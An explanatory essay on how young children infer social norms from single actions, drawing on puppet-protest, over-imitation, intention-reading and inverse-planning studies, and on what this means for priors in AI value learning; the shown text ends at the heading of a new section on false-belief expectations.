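# How children learn social norms from few examples, and what this implies for AI value learning

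## What a learner must work out from a few examples

Social norms are shared standards of what people in a group should or should not do, which members uphold through their reactions to one another. They appear in every known culture, but their content varies widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions rules against theft and rules about how close to stand to someone during a conversation. Children pick up the norms around them early, often without deliberate teaching, and in experiments three-year-olds infer rules from single actions. Developmental psychologists want to know how so little evidence can be enough. AI researchers face a related problem, value learning, in which a system must learn what people value from evidence because nobody can write it all in by hand.

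Suppose a newcomer to a country arrives at a house for dinner and sees the guest ahead of him take off her shoes at the door. Several explanations fit. The household may want everyone to go without shoes indoors, or it may ask this only of guests. The guest may do this at every house out of habit, whatever the household wants. Or her shoes may be wet from the rain. The newcomer has a few seconds to decide whether to take off his own shoes, and he cannot tell from what he saw which explanation is right, because she would have taken off her shoes in all four cases.

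### Norms, habits and intentions

Of these explanations, the house rule is a norm and the habit is not. Wet shoes are a temporary circumstance that gives the guest the goal of keeping the floor dry. The main terms are these.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | A shared standard of what people in a group should or should not do, which others uphold by their reactions | Someone objects, or stares, when a guest keeps her shoes on |
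| Regularity | What people in a group usually do, whether or not anyone thinks they should | Most people do it and nobody minds the exceptions |
| Convention | A pattern people keep to because others do, where a different pattern would serve as well | People switch once they expect everyone else to switch |
| Moral norm | A norm that people take to hold whatever others do and whoever permits a breach | People condemn the breach in other places too, and when an authority allows it |
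| Preference | One person's disposition to choose one thing over another | The person chooses it when alone and demands it of nobody |
| Intention | What a person is trying to bring about by an act | The person tries another way if the first fails, and stops on success |

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to act, or not to act, in a certain context, which enough people in a community both follow and demand of each other. Lining up to order coffee is a norm by this definition, while putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people do not demand it of each other. A learner needs evidence of both the behaviour and the demand, and much of it is hard to come by. The definition does not require sanctions, meaning responses that penalise a breach, because a community might keep a norm so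 well that nobody ever has to enforce it.

A learner can get evidence of norms from explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval, but all of these have gaps. People seldom state their rules, and when everyone obeys a prohibition, there is no behaviour to observe. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the standing in line follows a norm. Everyone would rather be served at once, so their patient waiting suggests a motive other than desire. People aren't praised for queueing, and disapproval, the clearest sign of a norm, comes only after someone has misbehaved.

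Another limit of watching behaviour, central to the philosopher Bicchieri's account in *Diagnosing Norms*, is that two practices can look identical even though people follow them for different reasons. Her test is to ask what people would do if others did otherwise. People would still use umbrellas in the rain if others stopped, but drivers would not stay on their side of the road if others switched. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967, the change went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to keep left while expecting everyone else to keep right. For Bicchieri, a social norm requires that people prefer to comply on condition that they hold two expectations: that most of the people who matter to them comply, and that those people think they ought to comply.

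She also warns that people's choices don't always show what they like. Someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it will choose vanilla every time, so an observer who infers their taste from that choice will be wrong.

Researchers usually distinguish moral norms from other norms with a set of questions that the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes an experimenter asking a child whether pushing someone off a swing would be wrong at another school, whether it would be wrong if the principal had no rule against it, and why. Children typically answer that it would still be wrong, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine in both cases. Turiel calls the pyjama rule a convention, but people do enforce it, and a rule with arbitrary content can still be a norm. Critics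 including Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt object that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of breaches as moral, so a definition tied to harm, injustice and rights fits those cultures poorly.

A newcomer who is sure he has met a norm must still work out its scope, meaning the people and situations it applies to. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms held in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. In *Normativity*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) explain that a norm binds anyone in equivalent circumstances, including the learner, but is usually valid only in some contexts. Hitting a person is fine in a boxing match, for example. So the newcomer should generalise readily from one guest to another, but much more cautiously from this house to the office.

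### Inductive biases and priors

A few examples fit many generalisations, so a learner also needs an inductive bias, which is anything other than the examples that makes it favour one generalisation over another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One thinks of the number line and guesses that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too. The other looks for strings that share characters with the original and guesses "3,4 -> 3". Both generalisations fit the example. Word learning poses the same problem, and *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a well-known bias that helps with it. People who hear a new word favour whole objects as its meaning, so they take "rabbit" to mean the animal rather than its ear.

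In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2024) reviews evidence that people tend to infer that what is common is right. In one study, experimenters told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". A newcomer with this bias would assume that whatever people regularly do at the door is a norm. Whether that served him well would depend on how often common behaviour is also a norm where he lives.

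An AI textbook explains in its section *7.6 Limitations* that a learner without any bias could only memorise, because the training examples determine the answers for the cases they cover and leave every other case open. Formal results show related limits on inferring values.

A prior is an inductive bias in numerical form, a set of probabilities that the learner gives to the hypotheses before seeing the examples. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term in this way. It may be innate, or a designer may choose it, or the learner may have formed it from earlier data. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a hypothesis h after an observation d:

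P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and P(d) is a constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose two newcomers, Mei and Tom, start with different expectations (the numbers are invented). Mei grew up where nobody wears shoes indoors. She gives 0.6 to a rule for everyone, 0.2 to a rule for guests, and 0.1 each to habit and wet shoes. Tom grew up where people keep their shoes on, and gives 0.1 to each of the two rules and 0.4 each to habit and wet shoes. All four hypotheses make the first guest's act certain, so P(d | h) is 1 for each, and seeing it leaves Mei 80% sure of some rule and Tom 20%. Then a second guest takes off dry shoes. Either rule makes this certain too. If the first guest acted out of habit or because of wet shoes, the second guest's act is a coincidence,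 with a probability of, say, 0.2. Mei's confidence in a rule therefore rises to 95% and Tom's to 56%. Another such guest raises them to 99% and 86%.

More evidence can therefore make up for a poor prior, provided the prior gave the truth some chance, but the evidence has to distinguish between the possible rules. Mei's odds between a rule for everyone and a rule for guests stay at three to one however many guests she sees arrive, because guests would act the same way under either rule. To change those odds, she needs to see what a family member does on coming home.

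### How language models come by their values

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input text into probabilities for what comes next. The first and largest stage of its training is pretraining. The training program feeds the network a passage, checks how much probability it gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody needs to mark the text as right or wrong. But the text includes advice columns, court rulings, novels and family quarrels, and a network will predict these better if its weights capture which acts people criticize and who criticizes them.

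After pretraining, a language model can continue a scam letter as readily as a sermon. Fine-tuning changes its behavior through further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Typically, people write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them. People then choose the better answer in each of many pairs, and a separate network learns to predict their choices. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that network. Another AI model can replace the human judges, but someone has to tell it what to look for.

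Written principles can do that job. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in training, and the document sets out how its models should act and why. A developer can use such a document to write example answers or instruct an AI judge, or can train the model on the text itself.

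A trained model can also learn a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The model is then in roughly the same position as the newcomer at the door, with a few cases to go on. What it learned during pretraining and fine-tuning serves as its prior.

### What "AI needs priors like a child's" can mean

On the "scale alone" view, AI systems that learn human values don't need built-in assumptions comparable to a child's. With enough data, model size and computation, a general-purpose learner will acquire such assumptions and come to generalise about values as people do. Few researchers state the view this strongly. Griffiths and colleagues call scale the most obvious factor behind the success of modern networks, but they also list training procedures and architectures. The view also can't coherently mean learning without any bias,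 since every network design favours some solutions over others. Which built-in assumptions the view rejects therefore depends on what its opponents mean by a prior.

Some people think children start with assumptions specific to social life, before any learning. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed the standard model of this, in which one inborn mechanism detects cues that a norm is present and works out its content, and another stores the norm and motivates people to comply with it and punish violations. On this model, children learn which norms hold locally, but not how to learn norms. Heyes rejects this view and argues that children first learn norms through general-purpose learning, which humans share with other animals, and later build more specialised skills through their dealings with other people.

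Their dispute is partly about how much a child has had the chance to learn. An early ability is good evidence of an inborn one only if it appears before the child has had enough information to learn it, and Heyes points out that adults constantly reveal their attitudes through emotional reactions and casual remarks.

The counterpart in AI would be an architecture designed around agents and rules, or an initial set of norms. In 2019, Malle and colleagues recommended giving an agent initial norms that it would extend and correct through learning, because they judged that it could not tell norms from desires or habits from observation alone. They were considering algorithms that predate today's language models. The opposing view, "scale alone", is that a general network trained on enough human data will find whatever social structure exists without either kind of design.

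Others mean assumptions the learner has formed from earlier data. In meta-learning, a developer instils these deliberately by training a network on many small tasks so that it learns new, similar tasks quickly. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) likens this to learning a prior. The bias is then in the network's starting weights, and *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) notes that one architecture can have very different biases depending on those weights. A prior can also be both designed and learned. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), researchers wrote down a prior, drew practice tasks from it, and trained a network on them until it had acquired the bias.

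Here, the "scale alone" view accepts that priors matter but holds that ordinary pretraining supplies them without anyone choosing the practice tasks. Griffiths and colleagues offer some support for this view, finding that pretraining can give a network biases quite unlike those of an untrained one, including biases for learning from few examples.

Language models train on trillions of words, at least ten thousand times the estimated 10 million to 100 million for a human learner. Models trained on the human quantity have much less impressive language abilities. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights*, every architecture also failed badly on tasks far outside the range of its meta-training. A claim that training prepares a model to learn values from a few examples therefore has to hold for communities and situations that are scarce in the training data.

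The remaining meaning concerns motives. A guest can know that a household wants shoes off and still walk in with them on. Sripada and Stich hold that people follow norms as ends in themselves, as when they tip in a restaurant they will never return to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes rival accounts, in which people comply to gain rewards, stay safe or meet others' expectations, and would stop if those reasons disappeared. If children do have an inborn motive to follow norms as ends in themselves, an AI system given only a child's assumptions about norms would still lack that motive.

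Defenders of "scale alone" need a stronger claim to answer this than to answer the other two. A network that predicts considerate and boorish guests equally well has the knowledge to imitate either. Defenders must therefore claim that as models grow, they acquire a disposition to act on the norms along with that knowledge, or at least that growth makes it easy to instil one with a little fine-tuning.

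## Experiments in which preschoolers treat one action as a rule

Two- and three-year-olds cannot follow an interview about the rules at other schools, so Turiel's questions are of little use with them. Developmental psychologists instead watch what a child does when someone else breaks a supposed rule. Children may follow a rule only to please an adult or stay out of trouble, but they have less to gain by objecting when a puppet breaks it, so many researchers take a protest to mean that the child thinks the rule applies to everyone. They count these protests, and most claims that three-year-olds infer norms are based on these counts.

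### A game, a puppet and a mistake

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) developed the standard procedure in *The Sources of Normativity*, working with 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centres. In one game, an adult fitted two pieces of wood together to make a bat, used it to push a block across a polystyrene board into a gutter at one end, and called this "daxing". She also tipped up the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated that as a mistake. The child then had a turn. Max, a hand puppet who had been away, then returned, announced that he was going to dax, and tipped up the board.

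Max did the same in the control tasks, but there the adult had shown pushing and tipping as two things one could do, without naming either, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. A child who just disliked tipping should have objected as much there. The researchers also separated protest in normative words, such as "It does not go like this!", from bare commands, such as "Take the stick!", because a command may express only the speaker's own wish. Three-year-olds used normative words significantly more often when tipping was a mistake than in the control tasks. Two-year-olds did not, but they did object more to the mistake when the researchers also counted commands.

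In that experiment, the children learned a rule in only one of the two conditions. In a second experiment, the adult taught another 24 three-year-olds a game with building blocks in every task, and Max then ignored the game and used the blocks in the ordinary way, to build something. The children protested if he had said he was joining the game, but hardly ever did if he had said he would rather build. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, marked the context by place instead of by words. Using a familiar object in the ordinary way was fine at one spot but a mistake at another, where the game was in force, and three-year-olds respected the difference.

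Three-year-olds also apply some rules only to certain people. *Young children's protest*, a critical review of this research (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015), lists a 2012 experiment in which children of this age objected to moral breaches by both members of their own group and outsiders, but enforced the rules of a game only on their own group.

In most of these games, though, an adult had told the children what the game was and how to play it, whereas the dinner guest at the door gets no such explanation.

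### A rule from an action alone

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, removed the verbal cues that an action was a rule. Their 64 participants, all within a few months of their third birthday, watched an adult do something new with odd objects in each of four tasks. In one, he pushed a block along a board with a suction cup. In another, he catapulted half a tennis ball from a cardboard tube. He never named the action or called it right. The child was then given the objects and told, "Now, you can have that." Afterwards, Max returned and used them differently for about 20 seconds.

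The researchers varied two things about the adult, which gave four groups of 16 children, but kept his action the same. For half the children, he sat at the same table, used the child's name and made eye contact three times during the action. For the other half, he was a stranger at a separate table, busy with his own work, who never looked at anyone. He also varied how he treated the objects. With some children, he took the objects from his own box as if he knew them well, and accompanied each step with a raised finger and a long hum. With others, he came upon an unfamiliar box, said "Huh, what's that?", put a finger to his chin, and shrugged after each step as though he were making up the action.

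Children protested on an average of 2.47 of the 4 tasks when the adult seemed to recognise the objects and 1.13 when he seemed to be inventing what to do with them. Whether he was teaching the children or ignoring them made no difference. The number of children in each group who protested at least once showed the same pattern. These results conflict with a prediction of "natural pedagogy", a prominent theory by Gergely Csibra and György Gergely. It holds that eye contact and the use of a child's name lead the child to treat what follows as general knowledge, so the children whom the adult addressed should have protested more.

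| | Adult seemed to recognise the objects | Adult seemed to invent the action |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the child | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Child watched a stranger at another table | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Besides normative language, these totals include commands, pointing to the object Max had left out, handing it to him, and telling on him to the experimenter.

Differences in copying do not explain why children protested more after watching an adult who seemed to know the objects. Children did copy this adult more faithfully, on 2.56 tasks against 1.75 for the improvising adult, so they might have protested only because Max was not doing what they had just done themselves. Schmidt and colleagues therefore compared tasks in which children had copied the adult to the same extent. When children had copied the whole action, they protested in 70% of tasks after a knowing adult and 42%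 after an improvising one. When they had copied only part of it, the figures were 48% and 16%. However, children who had not copied at all almost never protested (one of 20 cases).

The researchers propose that a confident manner suggests a rule because it makes the action look like something people in the culture commonly do. They acknowledge that it could equally reflect one man's past experience with his own box of objects. Similarly, if a dinner party guest has obviously taken off her shoes many times before, she could be following a private habit or a house rule. Nothing the children saw favoured a rule over a habit, so if they did infer one, that preference came from their own inductive bias.

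Children protested on roughly a quarter of the tasks even when the adult had improvised. Schmidt and colleagues wondered whether three-year-olds might be "promiscuous normativists", who read rules into most of what adults do. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) concluded that they are. The adult in these experiments gave no sign, in words or manner, that a norm applied, but three-year-olds still enforced one when a third party acted differently. Heyes, who doubts the conclusion, stresses that the children had very little evidence, since they saw one person perform the action once, in one setting, and nobody approved of it. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's short account of the findings, *Children overeagerly seeking social rules*, adds that the children inferred norms even where adults see none.

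Three-year-olds may assume by default that a deliberate action follows a rule, and then adjust. That would reconcile this finding with the 2011 result, in which protest fell by more than half when the adult seemed to be improvising. The adult's puzzlement and shrugs in 2011 were evidence against a rule, not just a lack of evidence for one. On this reading, children don't need positive evidence of a norm to protest, but evidence against one makes them protest less. Their prior would be closer to that of Mei, who expected a house rule from the start, than to Tom's.

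Children even enforce rules they know they invented. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to think up a way of playing with a toy. A new puppet then played with it a different way. Five-year-olds protested about equally often whether they had devised their way of playing with others or had both devised it and played alone. Three-year-olds also protested, but less often. Asking children to create a game with rules, rather than just to come up with a way to play, made no apparent difference.

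A child who has just made up a solitary game has no group norm to enforce, and the adult's one-off action in the 2016 experiment had no norm behind it either. In both cases the children enforced a rule that did not exist. The experiments therefore measure how readily children generalise from an action to a rule, but not how accurately they identify a community's real norms, because neither experiment involved a real norm.

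Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, argue that a false alarm of this kind may do little harm if the child soon drops the rule, but that a child who keeps demanding that others follow a non-existent rule risks rebukes or exclusion. They showed 48 three-year-olds two games. Half the children saw an adult demonstrate the games for their benefit, and half watched her play for herself. Five puppets then came in one after another and all played the other way, each adding evidence that people do not in fact play as the adult had. With the first puppet the groups did not differ, in line with the 2011 result. With the second, the children she had taught used normative words in an average of 0.42 of the 2 games, against 0.13 for the others. From the third puppet on, the researchers again found no difference.

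Teaching may thus make a rule more resistant to counterevidence without being necessary for children to infer the rule. The researchers had predicted a difference at the second puppet, which makes the result more credible, but the effect is small and appears at only one point in the sequence (p = 0.038). Even the children with a teacher used normative words in only about a fifth of the games. The adult also named the action in both groups ("Now I'm daxing"), so every child had a verbal hint.

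Children may also think it wise to follow rules more strictly than necessary in an unfamiliar place. Ritov, Engelmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Social Adaptation*, describe pilot data in which children watched friendly aliens at a traffic light. One always waited for green, one crossed on red only when the road was empty, and one never waited. The researchers expected children to prefer the flexible alien as a guide to an unknown planet, but the children chose the one that always waited.

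### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy actions that visibly do nothing to reach the goal. This is called over-imitation, and it seems to be another form of the same readiness to treat one action as a rule. In a classic experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, an adult used a series of actions, some of them useless, to get a reward out of a box. Children and chimpanzees copied all the actions when the box was opaque. When it was transparent and they could see which actions did nothing, the chimpanzees skipped the useless ones but the children still copied them. Over-imitation grows stronger with age and persists into adulthood, and researchers have since looked for it in language models.

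One explanation, which Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) proposed in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, is that a child who sees an adult do something on purpose automatically takes it to be causally necessary. This would explain why children sometimes keep performing useless actions after an experimenter has told them not to and given them a reason to stop. The explanation also has to allow for the fact that children can often say which actions are useless when asked.

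Kenward, Karlsson and Persson argued for norm learning in *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning* (2011). Most of the five-year-olds they questioned did not say the useless step was necessary, although most did say this of a comparable step that was. On this account, children know that the useless step doesn't affect the result, but perform it because they think it is part of how the thing is done. Another proposal, from Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter, is that children copy to be like the adult and get on with her, which requires neither a causal mistake nor a norm.

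These accounts differ on how a child should react when someone else skips the useless step. A child who copies to be liked has little reason to mind, while a child who has learned a norm should object. Kenward tested this in 2012 with a puppet that failed to knock on a jewel before putting it back, and concluded that preschoolers do enforce such steps. But Brandl and colleagues point out that the same children objected significantly more when the puppet tried to polish the jewels with a black marker pen instead of a cloth, which is a practical mistake and breaks no social norm. So we can't tell from objections alone whether a child sees the knock as obligatory or as part of getting the job done.

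Keupp and colleagues (2016) found that preschoolers copied useless actions less often when copying them had a material cost. Children who believed the actions were needed to reach the goal would have had good reason to copy them anyway, so the finding is evidence against an automatic causal belief, at least as the whole explanation. It does not show whether the children copied to follow a norm or to be like the adult, because a material cost could outweigh either motive just as easily.

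Children are also selective about whom and what they copy. In *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, Oláh and Király (2019) showed 45 three-year-olds one person who used tools conventionally and another who used them oddly. Each person then built a tower, and their techniques differed in one way. The children were more willing to copy the conventional person, whether or not the two had signalled that they were teaching. *An experimental examination of object-directed ritualized action in children across two cultures* describes earlier work in which children aged three to six watched adults move pegs and blocks. The children imitated more when the sequence was highly ritualised and left everything as it had been at the start. They then explained their own behaviour by appeal to convention.

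This last pattern is reasonable for a learner who wants to know what an action is for. A visible result explains an adult's movements, but when there is none, the learner needs another explanation, and "this is how we do it" is an obvious candidate. The mistaken-cause account explains the pattern less well, because there is no result that children could think the useless movements caused.

### When a group's actions and its reactions disagree

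A norm involves demands as well as behaviour, but in the experiments described so far, children saw someone act without seeing anyone demand anything. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, gave children both kinds of evidence and made them conflict.

The 44 participants, aged about three, watched videos of five adults getting a toy out of a container. Four used the same slow method, which included inefficient steps. The fifth used a method that took less than a third of the time. In one version, the four reacted to her with smiles, nods and a thumbs-up, and one of them called it a great way to do it. In another, they frowned, shook their heads and told her that this was not how to do it. In a third, they did not react. The child then had a turn, and the researchers repeated the procedure with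 two more containers.

Children were no more likely to try the quick method first when the group had approved of it. On average, they first tried the majority's method on 2.91 of the 3 containers when the group had approved of the fifth adult, 2.81 when it had disapproved, and 2.45 when it had not reacted. These differences were not statistically significant. To test whether children were just copying what they had seen most often, the researchers showed another group of children three adults using the slow method once each and one adult using the quick method three times. These children still tried the majority's method first on an average of 2.18 containers.

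This experiment is weak evidence that three-year-olds ignore disapproval. Each condition had only 11 children, and most of them chose the majority's method even when nobody reacted, so disapproval of the alternative could not have raised the figure much. The majority also never disapproved of its own method. A child who copied the four after they had praised the fifth was still using an acceptable method, so the majority's approval and behaviour conflicted less than they might seem to. Turner and colleagues discuss this difficulty and note that it would be odd to show a child a group that condemns what it does itself.

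The study also measured how the children chose to get a toy, not whether they protested. Four people using the same method is good evidence that it works, so the children may have copied the majority because its method seemed reliable, without thinking about what they ought to do. The result fits the tendency to infer that what is common is right, but it doesn't rule out this simpler explanation.

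### Does protest show that a child has inferred a norm?

Before the main tasks, the children in these experiments practiced correcting the puppet. In the 2011 study, the puppet Max tried to push a ball through a hole with his nose instead of using the hammer, and tried to draw with the wrong end of a pencil. If the child did nothing, Max asked how it worked, and if that failed, the experimenter asked the child to help him. Rakoczy and colleagues found that children who had stepped in more often during such warm-ups also protested more in the main tasks (a correlation of 0.46, or 0.32 after allowing for age). They suggest that some of the quiet children noticed the mistakes but were too shy to speak up.

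Every group had the same warm-ups, so the warm-ups cannot explain why children protested more after watching a knowing adult than after watching an improvising one. But they could have increased protest in every group, as Schmidt and colleagues noted. This matters most for the claim that children see rules where there are none, because the evidence for it in 2011 was the amount of protest after an improvised action.

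A child who says "You must do it like this" may also be trying to help. Brandl and colleagues discuss a 2013 study by Tunçgenç and colleagues of Turkish two- and three-year-olds, in which a puppet either would not play a game properly or could not, because its hands were tied. The children offered more help to the tied puppet, but they protested in normative words no less than they did at the unwilling one. Either they were using the same words for two purposes, or they did not realize that the tied puppet was unable to comply. Either way, normative language is a poor guide to whether a child is objecting to a broken rule.

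Brandl and colleagues offer two more alternative explanations. First, the children may have been reacting to a mismatch between what Max said and what he did, since he said he would dax and then did something else. This could explain much of the 2008 result, but not the results of experiments that marked the game by place or in which Max announced no particular action, as in 2011. Second, the children may have been defending the adult's authority. When Brandl's group repeated the daxing procedure, many children looked to the experimenter first and intervened only when she did not respond. However, a stranger absorbed in his own work is a weak authority, and the five-year-olds who enforced their own solitary games were not defending an adult's rule.

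Others object to the use of games. The rules of chess define what chess is, rather than regulating an activity that already existed. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that such rules are not social norms, so studies of them give limited evidence about how children come to understand norms. A child who says "That's not daxing" could be correcting the use of a word, like someone pointing out that an animal called a dog is a cat. This reading does not fit the 2011 experiment, in which nobody named the actions. It also does not fit a 2011 study by Vaish and colleagues, in which the three-year-olds had learned no game. Significantly more of them protested when one puppet tore up another's drawing than when a blank sheet was torn.

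The samples are small and come from a narrow range of places. The main comparison in 2011 had 32 children in each group, and the 2008, 2011 and 2015 experiments all recruited German-speaking children from daycare centres or preschools. Michael Tomasello is an author of all three papers, and of the 2016 and 2026 papers. Other teams have also produced protest with the procedure, in the Turkish study and the Austrian group's repetitions, but their results do not establish that children who grow up with less adult instruction, or less freedom to correct others, would respond to a single action in the same way.

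Heyes makes the most thorough challenge, since she accepts that children protest but denies that protesting requires any idea of a norm. In her account, people and other animals like what is familiar and find the unexpected unpleasant, so a child who has just seen an object go in one place feels uneasy when the puppet puts it in another, and wants the familiar outcome back. By 18 to 36 months, some children have also learned that "No!", "Stop!" and "must", which she calls "pushy words", get other people to change what they are doing. A child could then say "Must go in there!" without representing what anyone expects or approves of.

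An advantage of this explanation is that it easily covers younger children. *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019) reports that toddlers who have learned a simple game-like action will correct someone who does it differently, at an age when few could state a rule. Familiarity alone does not explain the 2011 result, because the children saw the same action in every group. But Heyes also argues that adults have often rewarded children for copying someone who acts without hesitation, so children may expect approval more strongly after watching a confident adult, and the puppet's deviation then threatens that approval.

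She also proposes experiments that could settle the question. Researchers could make the puppet's alternative action as familiar to the child as the adult's. If children protest because they dislike the unexpected, they should then protest less. Researchers could also first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If Heyes is right, these children should then protest when the puppet copies the adult. If children instead infer a norm from the adult's action, neither change should make much difference.

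## Infant and toddler studies of intention, helping and fairness, and their replications

A three-year-old who corrects a puppet has had years of being shown things, praised and told off, so correcting the puppet doesn't by itself show which of the child's assumptions about people were there from the start. Psychologists also test infants and toddlers, who have had less time to learn. Babies cannot follow instructions or explain themselves, so researchers measure how long babies look at something, where they look next, what they reach for, or how wide their pupils open.

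With these methods, psychologists have reported since the 1990s that very young children work out what people are trying to do, prefer those who help others, and expect equal shares. Most of these studies tested a few dozen children in a single lab. In 2015, researchers founded the ManyBabies Consortium to repeat such experiments in many labs at once. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the consortium's first decade, in which some well-known findings replicated and others did not.

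### Working out what someone is trying to do

In 1995, Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying to pull apart a toy dumbbell. The adult's hands kept slipping off the ends, so the toddlers never saw it come apart. When their turn came, they usually pulled it apart, about as often as toddlers who had watched the adult succeed. Toddlers who had watched a mechanical device make the same slipping movements pulled it apart much less often. A toddler who was only copying movements would have let their own hands slip off, so Meltzoff concluded that the toddlers who watched the adult had understood what the adult meant to do.

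György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds also consider why someone acts oddly. An adult switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own heads. When she was using both hands to hold a blanket around herself, only 21% did, and the rest pressed the lamp by hand. The researchers argued that the infants saw the blanket as her reason for using her head, and that they saw this reason did not apply to them.

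Later experiments challenged this explanation. In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues pointed out that babies have to lean on their hands to touch a lamp with their heads. The adult with free hands had rested them on the table, so babies could copy her movement but not that of the adult in the blanket. Miriam Beisert and colleagues argued in 2012 that the blanket had distracted the infants. Either explanation would account for the difference without assuming that infants reason about the adult's choices.

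Toddlers also act on the goals they infer. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult drop a marker and strain to reach it, or walk into closed cupboard doors with his arms full of magazines. Nobody asked the 18-month-olds for help or rewarded them, but 22 of 24 helped in at least one task. They helped less often in control tasks, such as one in which the adult threw the marker down on purpose. Helping in this way requires a toddler to recognise what the adult wants, but not to think that anyone ought to help.

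Younger infants understand less about other people's goals. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) summarises evidence that infants of 5 to 10 months can infer the goal of someone who reaches directly for an object. But if she first opens a box to get at it, they are more likely to think that opening the box was her goal.

### Inverse planning

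A person who plans starts with a goal and looks for a good way to reach it. An observer can work backward from the action to the goal by assuming that the person acts efficiently and asking which goal would make the action sensible. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. It uses Bayes' rule, with the possible goals as the hypotheses and the action as the observation. Because the observer assumes efficiency, P(action | goal) is high for actions that serve the goal with little effort and low for wasteful ones.

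Suppose a child watches her father cross the living room and thinks he is equally likely to be going to the bookshelf or to the door. He can pass the sofa on either side.

| Destination | Left of the sofa | Right of the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf | 3 steps | 6 steps |
| Door | 5 steps | 4 steps |

She assumes that people usually take the shorter way, and that each extra step makes a route half as likely. If he wants the bookshelf, the right-hand route is three steps longer than the left and an eighth as likely, so its probability is 1/9. If he wants the door, the right-hand route is one step shorter and twice as likely, so its probability is 2/3. He goes right, which is six times as likely if he wants the door, so her confidence that he wants the door rises from 50% to 86%.

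Suppose a laundry basket blocks the left-hand route. Her father would have to go right whatever he wanted, so she learns nothing from his choice and stays at 50%. Gergely and colleagues explained the lamp experiment in much the same way. An adult whose hands are full has little choice but to use her head, while one whose hands are free must have some reason not to use them. Meltzoff's result also fits, because tugging at the ends of a dumbbell makes sense only for someone who wants to pull it apart.

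The same reasoning can point to a rule. Suppose nothing blocks the left-hand route, but a new rug lies there, and the father goes right and ends up at the bookshelf. The child now knows his goal, but not why he took the detour. The detour had a probability of only 1/9 if there is no rule, but was certain if the family has a rule against walking on the rug. A child who gave such a rule a 10% chance beforehand should now give it 50%. However, the father could also be avoiding the rug because he dislikes walking on it, and she cannot tell which from one detour.

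All this depends on the efficiency assumption. If the father picks a side at random, the child learns nothing from his route. AI researchers who infer a person's rewards from behaviour face the same problem.

Researchers disagree about whether infants are born expecting actions to be efficient, and even older children do not always seem to use that expectation. *Adults, but not preschoolers or toddlers integrate situational constraints* measured people's predictions by tracking where they looked before an action was complete. Adults adjusted their predictions to what the situation allowed the actor to do, but toddlers and preschoolers did not.

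Results conflict on whether children expect someone to go for the same object again or follow the same path. Ganglmayer (2019) describes a study in which two objects swapped places and infants looked ahead to the object the agent had gone for before, in its new position. But when Daum and colleagues ran a similar test in 2012 with an animated fish, only three-year-olds and adults anticipated the correct goal, while two-year-olds anticipated both the goal and the old path. These tests require a prediction within moments, whereas Meltzoff's toddlers could take their time with the dumbbell, so a child who fails them might still be able to infer a goal.

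### What toddlers expect of someone who doesn't know

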